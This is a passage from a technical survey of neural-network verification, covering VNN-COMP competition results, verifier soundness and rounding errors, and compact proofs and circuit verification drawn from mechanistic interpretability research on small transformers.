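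The percentages also depend on how each benchmark's designers chose the instances. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks, removed images that a simple method could already verify. One 2026 benchmark gives a better idea of what happens across a whole test set. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six image classifiers, with up to 1,000 seconds for each, and only 5% of the runs timed out.

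These six networks were specially trained to be easier to verify, which made them less accurate. One classified 83.5% of its test images of animals and vehicles correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 95% on the same images. For 66.0% of the images, the verifier proved that the network would still answer correctly after any change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in each colour value. For a limit of 8/255, a network with the same architecture classified only 57.2% of the images correctly, and the verifier proved robustness for 35.5%.

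### Transformers

The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and their designers replaced one standard operation with a simpler one. They are still hard to verify because they multiply together values that both depend on the input, and these products don't split into two linear cases as a ReLU unit does.

A tool called ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 instances in the benchmark for these networks, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This may be a real advance, but some of the proofs may be false. ACT had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, and this one would be unlikely to expose a false proof because the α,β-CROWN team, which designed it, removed most of the instances with a known counterexample.

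*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability (2026)* mainly aims to certify findings about a model's internal parts, but it also tries to verify the outputs of language models. It covers GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and the much smaller BERT-tiny. For GPT-2, the property is that the most likely next token, out of a vocabulary of 50,257, stays the same when the numbers that represent the prompt change by at most a small amount ε. With ε = 0.002, the method certified this property for 40% of 50 samples.

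The method estimates an error and multiplies it by a safety factor, so these certificates aren't strict proofs. With a factor of 1.5, some certificates were wrong. Doubling the estimated error removed every known mistake in 450 checks on the two models, but such checks can't guarantee that the factor is always large enough. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, and the property covers only one token of output.

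### How often are the verifiers wrong?

In 2026, α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result, Vibecheck had none, NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. These counts include invalid or missing counterexamples, so they don't show how many proofs were false. Another tool, Agate, had 955 incorrect results, which its developer blamed on a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

The counts can also be too low. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they can detect a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample. The SoundnessBench benchmark addresses this with planted counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. Of its 60 instances, α,β-CROWN disproved 45 and PyRAT only 7. In some theoretical cases, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can efficiently find planted behaviour even with full access to the weights.

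Vibecheck makes the question of trust more pressing. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and call it "vibe-coded", meaning that a language model wrote the code from instructions. It did very well in competition, but that doesn't show that the program is sound.

A verifier that produces certificates, as described in the first section, avoids this problem. Take the claim that ReLU(x − y) + y never exceeds 1 when x and y are between 0 and 1. The certificate records a split into two cases, x ≥ y and x < y. In the first case, the output equals x, so a counterexample would need x > 1. But x ≤ 1, and adding the two inequalities gives the contradiction 0 > 0. The second case is the same with y in place of x.

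For a larger network, the certificate records many splits and gives a list of multipliers for each final case. The checker multiplies each inequality by its multiplier, adds the results and confirms that the sum is a contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) extended a verifier called Marabou to produce these certificates. On the aircraft networks, Marabou produced them in almost all cases and took little extra time.

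Certificates don't make the underlying problem easier, since a search that ends with a billion cases needs a certificate that covers all of them. VNN-COMP doesn't require certificates yet, although Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal. Most of the "proofs" in the table are therefore verdicts from large programs, not formal proofs that a simple program has checked.

### Spreading the work over several processors

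Memory is another obstacle. A single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone, and the verifier must also store the coefficients of all the lines. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used two GPUs to test two ways of dividing this data among multiple GPUs.

The first method divides both the weights and the coefficients. It cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. But in deeper networks it has to use intervals for some of the inner layers, which makes the bounds much looser. For a network with six layers, they differed from the single-GPU bounds by 750 or more. They were still sound, but would rarely be tight enough to prove anything.

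The second method divides only the stored weights and reassembles each layer when the calculation reaches it. It gave bit-for-bit the same bounds as one GPU and reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks. It also completed a proof for the larger CIFAR-100 network. During branch-and-bound, however, the adjustable slopes for each unit, which this method doesn't divide, took up more memory than the weights.

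Extra processors let larger networks fit into memory and can check more cases at once. But if each undecided unit doubles the number of cases, a thousand times as many processors could handle only about ten more units in the same time. Understanding what the network computes might help more, by showing how one argument can cover many cases.

### Most proofs concern the neighbourhood of one input

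For the vision transformers, each property covers a single photograph and every change of at most 1/255 in each of its 3,072 colour values. Each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, which allows about 10^1,465 different images, too many to test individually. But there are about 10^7,398 possible images of that size, so each proof covers a tiny fraction of the network's possible inputs. The proof shows that the label stays the same across the covered images but does not establish that the label is correct.

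Verification researchers can reply that the method does not require such small regions. The ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of flight conditions. Another benchmark, cersyve, concerns networks that certify the safety of a control system, and its properties cover every state within fixed limits. Three tools solved all 12 of its instances. A new version of the competition's specification language can also express properties that compare a network's outputs on different inputs, such as monotonicity, which requires an output to move in only one direction as an input increases. The verifiers found a counterexample to each of 50 monotonicity properties of the ACAS Xu networks.

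This reply is convincing for control systems, which have a few inputs with a physical meaning. The cersyve systems, for example, have two to six inputs. It is much less convincing for images or text, where nobody knows how to describe the relevant inputs except by starting from examples.

### Rounding can change the answer

As the first section explained, rounding in the deployed network can invalidate a proof about real numbers. The verifier's calculations may also contain rounding errors.

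In 2025, the VNN-COMP organisers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of incorrect results for SobolBox, a tool that relies on sampling and doesn't claim to be sound, rose from 55 to 437.

On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 instances and α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so they contradicted each other on at least 19. Neither tool lost any points with no tolerance, but NNV had 19 incorrect results in total with the small tolerance. NNV includes a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which might explain some of its claimed proofs.

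For 2026, the organisers specified which software replays counterexamples and stopped accepting inputs even slightly outside the stated region. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scoring repeatable but doesn't settle borderline cases for other implementations.

The first of two main replies is to prove the property with a margin larger than any possible rounding error. Suppose a unit adds up 1,000 products whose absolute values total 100. With 32-bit numbers, the standard bound on the rounding error is about 0.006, whatever the order of the additions. That may be acceptable for one unit, but errors can grow as they pass from layer to layer. If the hardware does the additions in 16 bits, the bound for the same sum is nearly 100, which is too large to be useful.

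The second reply is to analyse the floating-point program, including every rounding step. The proof then applies to the software that runs, but the verifier has many more details to handle. PyRAT takes an intermediate approach. Its developers say that it accounts for floating-point errors when it runs on a CPU, but not when it runs on the GPUs that make large networks manageable.

### From the world to a list of numbers

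A verifier can prove statements only about the numbers that enter and leave a network. The developers of Vehicle, a language for specifying programs that contain neural networks, call the difference between such statements and the properties people care about the "embedding gap". Even for ACAS Xu, somebody has to decide what "directly ahead" means, convert it to an angle, and rescale that angle to match the network's input scale. A mistake in any of these steps could produce a valid proof of the wrong property.

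The gap is much wider for text. Part of the safeNLP benchmark is about recognising when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. Its designers varied such questions by changing letters and words and by having a language model rephrase them. Another model turned each sentence into a list of numbers. The designers then drew the smallest box around each group of variations and asked whether a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

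A proof for such a box doesn't cover a rephrasing that falls outside it. The box may also contain points that match no sentence, or that match a sentence with a different meaning. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any question a user could type. The proofs also cover only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the much larger model that produces the numbers.

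Vehicle lets people write a property in terms of the original problem, such as distances in metres, and state separately how these quantities become the network's inputs. It generates the questions for the verifier and passes the verifier's result to a proof assistant, which can use it in a proof about the whole system. This should prevent many mistakes with units and scaling. But it can't help if nobody has defined a term the property depends on, such as "a question about whether the chatbot is human".

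For cooperation between language models, defining the required property might be easier than proving it. The model must cooperate whenever its prompt contains a valid proof that its opponent will cooperate. A simple program can recognise valid proofs, so this set of prompts has an exact description. However, the prompts vary in length, and changing a single symbol can make a proof invalid. A box that contained every prompt with a valid proof would almost certainly also contain prompts with invalid proofs, which the model is supposed to treat differently.

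## Using an understanding of the model to shorten the proof

Understanding how a network works might make it possible to prove things about it with far fewer cases than branch-and-bound needs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tried this on small transformers. Mechanistic interpretability means working out from the weights which algorithm a network has learned. The paper turned such an explanation into a proof that the model's accuracy is at least some number. A proof is compact if it is much shorter than one that runs the model on every input.

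Unlike most properties in the previous section, an accuracy bound covers the whole set of possible inputs and concerns whether the answers are right, although it allows some wrong ones.

### A transformer that finds the largest number

The task, Max-of-K, is to read K whole numbers and output the largest. In the main experiment K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, so there are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 models from different random starting points. Each was trained on 384,000 random inputs, less than 2.5% of the total, and the models' average accuracy over all inputs was 99.92%.

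Each model is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. It computes a score for every possible answer and outputs the answer with the highest score. Leaving out some small effects of position, the score of an answer w on the input t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄ is

D(t₄, w) + a₁C(t₁, w) + a₂C(t₂, w) + a₃C(t₃, w) + a₄C(t₄, w).

- **Attention:** the weights a₁ to a₄ are positive and add up to 1. Each aᵢ is proportional to e^s, where s is an attention score that depends on tᵢ and on the last number.
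- **Copying:** C(t, w) is the amount that the number t adds to the score of w when it gets all the attention.
- **Direct path:** D is a small extra effect of the last number, which bypasses the attention head.

The tables behind these terms show that the model uses a simple algorithm, attending mostly to the largest number and copying it. The attention score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in the number, almost regardless of the last number in the input, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. In the copying table, each number t nearly always adds more to the answer t than to any other answer. If the input contains 42 and three much smaller numbers, nearly all the attention goes to 42. If it contains 42, 41 and two much smaller numbers, the attention splits about 77 to 23 between 42 and 41, and the details of the copying table matter more. Copying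 is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest number is that small in only about 0.01% of inputs.

### A program that turns explanations into bounds

The proofs use a program called a verifier. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, define it as a program V that takes a model's weights θ and an explanation π and returns a number such that

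**V(θ, π) ≤ the true accuracy of θ, for every π.**

The inequality has to hold even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can lower the bound but can't make it wrong. The full proof consists of a general theorem, which establishes the inequality for all weights, and a record of running V on the model's weights. The theorem is short compared with the record, so the length of the proof is roughly proportional to V's running time.

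A verifier that always returns 0 is valid, but its bound rules nothing out. One that runs the model on every input returns the exact accuracy without any explanation of the model, but its proof is very long. The aim is to get close to the exact accuracy in much less time.

The length of a proof doesn't include the work of finding the explanation. Some of the Max-of-K proofs, for example, use a table listing how far below the largest number the other numbers must be for the model to be reliable. The obvious way of computing this table takes longer than running the model on every input, but the verifier only has to check a table it is given.

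Gross and colleagues present the general theorems as ordinary mathematics and don't print the records of the computations. The theorems concern real numbers, while the verifiers ran in floating-point arithmetic. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can close this gap, but leave it to future work.

### From every input to three numbers at a time

Running the model on all 16,777,216 inputs takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) operations. A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average.

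Let m be the largest number in the input and w some wrong answer. Let v(t) be the lead that w would have over m if all the attention went to t, including the effect of the direct path. Since the attention weights add up to 1, the actual lead of w is the weighted average of v(t₁) to v(t₄). So w loses to m exactly when

e^s(t₁)·v(t₁) + e^s(t₂)·v(t₂) + e^s(t₃)·v(t₃) + e^s(t₄)·v(t₄) < 0.

As long as the last number and m stay the same, each term depends on only one of the numbers. In the input 17, 5, 42, 9, we can keep 42 as the largest number and 9 as the last, and fill the other two places with copies of whichever of the four numbers has the greatest term. This can't reduce the sum. So if the model is right no matter which of the four numbers fills both places, it is also right on the original input.

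The verifier therefore only needs to consider inputs with at most three different numbers. There are 87,360 ways to choose the largest number, the last number and a third number below the largest, with a few variants of each for the number of copies. The verifier assumes the worst possible order. The verification takes about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer than before, and proves an accuracy of 95.3% on average across the 151 models.

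### From three numbers to two

The computation this proof requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. To reduce it, the verifier has to avoid checking every combination of three numbers.

The explanation suggests a way to shorten the proof, because a number far below the largest gets so little attention that its exact value hardly matters. In the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, copying typically favours the right answer by at least 7 points. A number one step below the largest can add about 13 points to a wrong answer, but a number three steps below can add only about 1. The verifier can therefore treat all numbers that are at least some gap below the largest as if they were the worst of them. It counts inputs with numbers inside the gap as errors, and these make up about 6.9% of all inputs for that model.

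The verifier also bounds the effects of attention, copying and the direct path separately, which can loosen the bound much more. Suppose one part of the model contributes 10y and another contributes −10y, where y is 0 or 1. The total is always 0, but the two minimums are 0 and −10, so adding them gives a lower bound of −10. Moving the first part's average contribution for each y into the second part before taking the minimums reduces this loss. In this example, the lower bound becomes exactly 0. For the Max-of-K models, this change raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

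Further proofs approximate the attention scores, which form a 64 × 64 table with one row for each possible last number. The table is nearly the product of a single column and a single row, so 128 numbers describe it almost completely. The verifier uses this approximation and adds a bound on its error. It can treat the direct path similarly.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
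| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Same, with approximate attention | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| Same, with approximate attention and direct path | 2^21 | 61.0% |
| Same, with attention errors bounded one matrix at a time | 2^21 | 28.3% |

Even the last bound isn't vacuous, since a program that always answered 63 would be right on only 6.1% of inputs. But the last three proofs take no less computation to check than the one above them. They reduce the work on attention and the direct path, while the verifier still has to compute the full copying table because nobody had found a shorter argument for that part.

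The savings are much larger for longer inputs. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models, including some that find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. With 20 numbers there are about 1.3 × 10^36 inputs, and running a model on all of them would take around 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3. The three-number proof took less than two minutes and gave an average bound of 88.4%, compared with 94.1% for 5 numbers and 91.4% for 10.

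All these percentages assume that every input is equally likely. An opponent who could choose the input might pick one of the failures. The verifier bounds groups of inputs separately, so somebody could recalculate the guarantee for a different distribution. The new guarantee would be weak if that distribution were concentrated on the unproved cases.

### Do better explanations give better bounds?

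Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. They also left fewer "unexplained dimensions", which is roughly the number of values the verifier must look up because the explanation doesn't determine them. The number falls from about 2^30 for running every input to 2^14 for the three-number proof and 2^12 or 2^13 for the others. Some of the relationship between proof length and unexplained dimensions is unsurprising, since a verifier that looks up more values usually does more arithmetic.

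The same proof strategy tends to give a tighter bound for models that match the explanation more closely. The approximation of attention by a single row and column fits some of the 151 models better than others. One measure of the fit is the ratio of the strength of the main pattern in the attention table to that of the next strongest, which averages about 620. For one family of proofs, the fitted line rises from a bound of 54% of the true accuracy at a ratio of 500 to 60% at a ratio of 800. The effect is noisy, with the ratio accounting for 41% of the variation between models in the main experiment and 22% to 42% in the experiments with longer inputs or more numbers.

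Within one kind of proof, more faithful explanations go with tighter bounds, but proofs that use more understanding have looser bounds overall, because they use it to leave out details of the model. A shorter description loses some information unless the model follows the explanation perfectly.

### Small errors that the proof can't cancel

The approximate attention table leaves out a remainder that looks like random noise. In the model studied most closely, the remainder changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. On the same scale, each step up in the number adds about 7, so the remainder is harmless.

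However, finding 1.85 means multiplying the four matrices that produce the remainder, which the shortest proofs have to avoid. Gross and colleagues tried several ways of bounding the product without computing all of it. The last column of the table divides each bound by 7 to show how far apart two numbers must be before the error can no longer reverse their order.

| Method | Bound on the error | Steps between numbers |
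|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some of them and bound the rest | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the largest stretching factors of the four | 43 | 6 |
| Bound row differences one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four | 2,732 | 390 |

The last bound is useless because no two numbers in the vocabulary are more than 63 steps apart. The bound of 97 still proves something, but switching to it from the second method cut the proved accuracy for this model from 63.5% to 29.3%.

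An error bound can grow much faster than the real error when a proof ignores cancellation. Suppose 32 numbers each have an error of size e, and a matrix combines them using entries of size 1/√32 with random signs. Each output then adds up 32 errors of size e/√32, but most of these cancel, so the typical total is still about e. A proof that uses only the sizes of the errors and entries has to cover the case where nothing cancels, which gives a bound of √32 × e, or about 5.7e. After four such matrices the bound is 1,024e, and after ten it is about 34 million times e, although the real error has hardly grown.

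For these small models, researchers can always multiply the matrices and accept a longer proof. This gets harder in ordinary networks, which have nonlinear steps between the matrices. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that any number of linear layers of equal size can be combined into a single matrix, but a ReLU between them prevents this.

Gross and colleagues identify the accumulation of such errors as the main obstacle to compact proofs. They suspect that there is often no short reason why the errors in a network cancel, in which case a better explanation wouldn't help. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, though the result would no longer be a proof of the bound.

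Small errors also cause trouble for exact tests of what a network has learned. Jha, in *Noise-Tolerant Verification of Compositional Boolean Recovery*, describes a network only a few hundred bit-flips away from the parity rule, which determines whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. The rule is very short, but the exact formula for the network has 24,998 terms, so a test for equality would reject it. Jha instead tests whether the network is close enough to a simple rule to exclude all other rules of the same complexity.

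### Adding a ReLU layer

The Max-of-K models contain no ReLU units, which caused much of the difficulty in the previous section. Wu and colleagues studied networks with one layer of ReLU units and no attention. The input is two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, which gives 14,400 possible inputs. The correct output is the rearrangement that results from combining the two.

According to their explanation, the score of an answer depends only on how that answer differs from the correct one. The correct answer should then win by the same margin on every input. The verifier uses this as follows:

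1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Run it on one input to find the margin between the correct answer and the best wrong one.
3. For each input, bound how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which this difference is smaller than the margin. The real network must be right on all of them.

Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average, while the verifier took 0.75 seconds. The difference is small, but the verifier's computation grows with the square of the number of rearrangements instead of the cube. The verifier proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 trained networks and proved nothing for roughly half.

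Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not match the explanation. For example, some lacked part of the structure that makes the margin equal for all inputs. The average bound was 91.7% among the 55 networks that had no such mismatch.

Yip and colleagues looked at a ReLU layer inside a transformer, although they fixed the attention so that it treated both inputs equally. The task was addition modulo 59, which works like adding hours on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had found that this layer doubles the frequency of certain waves, but they established this by running all 3,481 inputs. Yip and colleagues explained how the layer does it, using the identity

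∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π and k is one of a few frequencies the network uses. The right-hand side is greatest when c is the correct answer to a + b. The integral on the left is the area under a curve, and each of the layer's 512 units contributes something like one rectangle under it. Proving that the layer works then comes down to bounding the error of these rectangles. Since the curve is never very steep, the widths and positions of the rectangles give a bound for all inputs at once, without running any of them.

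This goes further than the Max-of-K proofs by explaining a nonlinear layer in time at most proportional to its number of weights. But the guarantee covers only that layer's output, not the accuracy of the whole model, and applies to a much smaller set of inputs.

### Proofs as a test of explanations

Before Wu and colleagues began, other researchers had published two explanations of the same networks. According to one, the networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply those matrices. According to the other, they sort rearrangements into families called cosets. Both were based on real patterns in the weights, so it wasn't obvious how to choose between them.

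Wu and colleagues wrote a verifier for the coset explanation, but it gave a bound of 0% for every network. They couldn't get a useful bound from the matrix explanation either, because it didn't specify how the ReLU units carry out the multiplication. The researchers who proposed cosets had tested their idea by changing parts of a network and observing the effects. When Wu and colleagues made the same changes to a network that couldn't be using cosets, the results also pointed towards cosets, so passing that test was only weak evidence for the explanation.

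Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, develop this into a general argument. They use the philosophy of science to ask what makes one explanation better than another, and two of the qualities they look for are accuracy and simplicity. Many methods measure how accurately an explanation fits a network, but simplicity is harder to define. A compact proof provides numbers for both, since the tightness of the bound reflects accuracy and the length of the proof reflects simplicity. An explanation is better if it gives a tighter bound at the same length, or the same bound with a shorter proof. (Jaburi also worked on the proofs about rearrangements, so this isn't an independent endorsement.)

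I would trust a good score on this test much more than a bad one. If a short proof establishes an accuracy near 100%, the explanation must have captured most of what matters for that behaviour. A vacuous bound might only mean that a good explanation was turned into a clumsy proof. Wu and colleagues accept that their coset verifier, for example, may have relied on unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions. The test also works only where somebody can specify the right answer.

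### The largest and most natural tasks so far

The task with the most possible inputs is finding the largest of 20 numbers between 0 and 63, and the model for it has fewer than 9,000 weights. It is probably also the most natural of these tasks, since the others are combining rearrangements and adding on a 59-hour clock. None of the proofs covers a model that processes language or images.

Gross and colleagues chose such a simple task to find out whether any formal argument about a trained transformer could take less computation than running it on every input. It can take far less. Scaling up requires progress on both the explanation and the error bounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe useful bounds for much larger models as an open problem. Explanations of real models are also hard to confirm. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) know of no established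 way to obtain provably correct circuits for real-world transformers.

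## Checking claims about circuits inside a model

A circuit is a part of a network thought to carry out a particular task. It consists of components, such as neurons or attention heads, and the connections between them. The proofs in the previous section used explanations to bound the performance of a whole model or layer. Some work from 2026 tries to prove claims about the circuits themselves, for example that a circuit gives the same answers as the full network or follows a short program.

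### How researchers usually test circuits

Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by ablation. They switch off everything outside the circuit and check whether the output stays the same on sample inputs. They also switch off parts of the circuit to see whether the output changes.

Switching a part off often means setting its output to 0, which can be misleading. Suppose a unit outputs 5 for every input and a later layer subtracts 5. The unit carries no information about the input, but setting its output to 0 changes the result. Researchers therefore often replace a part's output with its average, or with its value on another input. These replacements are all forms of patching.

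The choice of samples can also mislead. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + 10·ReLU(x − 0.9), and somebody tests it on 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Removing the second unit doesn't change these three results, so the first unit looks like the whole circuit. But on the input 1, the network returns 2 and the first unit alone returns 1.

### Circuits that agree over a whole region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a neural network verifier to rule out such surprises within a region. Let G(x) be the output of the full network and C(x) the output of the circuit, with everything outside the circuit held at fixed values. For a set of inputs Z and a tolerance δ, they require that

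**|C(x) − G(x)| ≤ δ for every x in Z.**

Verifiers normally analyse one network at a time. Hadad and colleagues therefore combine the network and the circuit into a larger network that takes one input and returns both outputs. They then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ.

A second requirement covers patching, where the circuit receives a fixed input x while the removed parts take the values they would have for some other input in a region Z′. The circuit's output must stay within δ of G(x) whichever input in Z′ supplies those values. This avoids the arbitrary choice between zeros and averages, but someone still has to choose Z′.

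To find a small circuit, the algorithm starts with the full network and goes through its components one by one, from the last layer to the first. It deletes a component if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still meets the requirement. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same search with ordinary tests on sample images instead of proofs.

The table gives the results for the first requirement. Each circuit covers three images and small changes to them, for example up to 0.01 per pixel for handwritten digits. For the classifiers, C and G are the scores of the correct class. Circuit sizes are averages, and the fourth column shows how many of the circuits found by testing met the requirement over the whole region.

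| Network | Components | Circuit found by testing | Met the requirement | Circuit found by proof | Time for proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

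Testing took less than a second on average, but most of the circuits it found failed somewhere in the region. This is probably due in part to the search, which keeps deleting components until little of the tolerance is left, so a tiny change to the image can push the circuit past it. The pass rate also depends on the requirement. In another experiment on digits, the correct class had to keep only half of its original lead over the runner-up. This time 73% of the circuits found by testing passed, although they had only 5.2 neurons on average, compared with 12.0 for the circuits found by proof.

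Proofs don't always lead to larger circuits. Under the patching requirement, the proved circuits for digits averaged 17.0 neurons, while those found by testing with zeros averaged 20.0. But the proved circuits for CIFAR-10 kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, which hardly simplifies the network.

The circuits also grow with the region. When each pixel of a digit could change by 0.05, the proved circuits contained an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons. All these networks are small (the one for digits has 10,479 parameters), and each circuit describes what the network does near three images. Anyone who wanted to know how the network recognises a 7 in general would still have to find out what the circuits have in common.

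### When is a circuit as small as possible?

Smaller circuits are usually easier to understand, but "as small as possible" can mean several things. For example, a network with three parts might compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, which always equals x. For positive x, removing any one part gives a wrong answer, so each looks necessary. But the two ReLU parts cancel, and removing both leaves the output unchanged.

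Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit. Each must meet the chosen requirement, and they differ in what would break it:

- **Quasi-minimal:** the circuit contains at least one part whose removal breaks it.
- **Locally minimal:** removing any single part breaks the circuit, as in the example.
- **Subset-minimal:** removing any group of parts breaks the circuit.
- **Cardinally minimal:** no circuit with fewer parts meets the requirement.

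A binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit among n components in only about log n checks. One pass that tries removing each component takes n checks. Repeating the passes until no more components can be removed takes up to about n² checks and guarantees local minimality.

A single pass finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. Hadad and colleagues prove that this property, called monotonicity, holds when the circuit meets both requirements at once and Z′ contains Z. Their proof also assumes that if some parts' values on one input are combined with other parts' values on a second input, some single input in Z′ produces that combination.

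This last condition is much too strong for ordinary networks. The values in the first layer determine those in the second, so first-layer values from one image can't occur with second-layer values from another unless both images produce the same second-layer values. The condition therefore fails whenever the second layer responds to changes in the input. Monotonicity might still hold for some other reason, but Hadad and colleagues don't report checking it. This leaves the claim that the circuits are subset-minimal without a proof, though it doesn't affect the proofs that they agree with the network.

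The same gap affects a method for finding the smallest possible circuit. A blocking set is a group of parts whose removal makes the full network fail the requirement. If monotonicity holds, every valid circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set. Ten blocking sets with no parts in common would therefore show that every valid circuit has at least ten parts. In experiments on 50 images of digits, some circuits from the single-pass search matched this method's lower bound.

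### Checking a circuit against a program

A proof that a circuit agrees with its network doesn't explain what either computes. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) compares circuits with short, human-readable programs. One task is to close a quotation with the right kind of mark, which the program does by finding the opening mark and copying its type. The other is the same task with square and curly brackets.

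Somani specifies a set of prompts D and checks four properties of a circuit:

- **Equivalence:** for every prompt in D, the circuit makes the same choice as the program.
- **Necessity:** for every connection in the circuit, removing it changes the choice on at least one prompt in D.
- **Invariance:** irrelevant changes to the prompt, such as different text inside the quotation, don't affect the choice.
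- **Robustness:** the choice stays the same if every number in the model's final internal state changes by at most ε.

To check equivalence, Somani writes the circuit as equations and has a solver look for a prompt in D on which the circuit and the program differ. The comparison covers only the choice between the two closing marks, not the model's scores for other tokens.

The first experiments used a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. Each task had 128 possible inputs. The circuit for the quotes task had three connections and the circuit for the brackets task had six. The solver verified all four properties for both. Running each circuit on all 128 inputs would be enough to establish equivalence, but not robustness, which covers infinitely many changes to the internal state.

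If the model has no normalisation step at the end, a simple formula gives the exact limit on those changes. The score of a token t is then u_t · r + b_t, where r is the final internal state and u_t and b_t are fixed weights. Suppose the correct token leads another token by 0.07, and subtracting the other token's weights from its own gives 2, −1 and 0.5. Changing each number in r by at most ε can reduce the lead by at most (2 + 1 + 0.5)ε = 3.5ε, so the correct token stays ahead as long as ε is below 0.02. Nobody has shown which changes to a prompt would keep the internal state within such a limit, so the limit alone can't guarantee that the model will make the same choice when the prompt is reworded.

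### Building a circuit to verify

Somani then moved to a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 144 attention heads. Some operations in standard transformers are hard for solvers, including the division in each normalisation step. Somani replaced some of these operations with simpler ones and removed the normalisation after training. These changes made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of about 24.7, compared with 23.0 for the standard design.

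Even in this model, it was hard to find a small circuit that was always right. Somani searched three times and tested the circuits on new prompts each time. The first two circuits for quotes made no mistakes, but the third, with 17 connections, got 1 of 512 prompts wrong. For brackets, the first circuit was right on 247 of 256 prompts and the second on 255 of 256. The third was right on all 512, but it had 340 connections and included every attention head. The two tasks need essentially the same algorithm, so a simple task doesn't guarantee a simple circuit.

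Somani therefore changed the model to create a circuit that was easy to verify:

1. Fix a list of 1,280 prompts about quotes as the domain D.
2. Select two attention heads from a circuit that the earlier search found.
3. For each head, find a short program that decides where the head should look, using only the tokens and their positions.
4. Install the programs in place of the heads' learned rules for directing attention.
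5. Freeze the rest of the model and train only the weights with which these heads read and write information.
6. Search for a circuit again, and verify the result.

Step 5 is there because of an earlier failure. When Somani trained the whole model after installing the programs, the model learned to close quotes correctly, but removing both programs didn't change its choices. The original model already had a backup route, and it still got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right with both heads switched off. Freezing everything outside the heads ensures that the model with the heads switched off is exactly the same before and after training, so training can't create a new way around the programs, though the old backup route remains.

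The final circuit has three connections, which lead from the input tokens to the first layer of ordinary units, then to one of the program heads, and then to the scores for the two quotation marks. It chose correctly on all 1,280 prompts, and removing any one connection changed the choice on 640 of them. The choice was also robust for every ε up to about 0.015. Checking all four properties with exact fractions instead of rounded numbers took 67 seconds.

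This model is much larger than those in the previous section, but the proof covers far less. It goes through the 1,280 prompts one at a time, so it isn't a compact proof, and it gives no guarantee for any other prompt. Somani reports a counterexample outside the list, a short artificial input.

The proof also covers only the circuit running alone, with the rest of the model's contributions set to zero. The complete model chooses correctly on the same prompts, but Somani established this by running it. On a new prompt, the other components' effects on the scores could outweigh the circuit's. The backup route makes this concern realistic, since most of the model's correct choices don't depend on the program heads.

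### Recovering source code from weights

If a short program provably behaved like a whole network, people could reason about the program instead of the weights. The program would serve as source code for behaviour the network learned in training.

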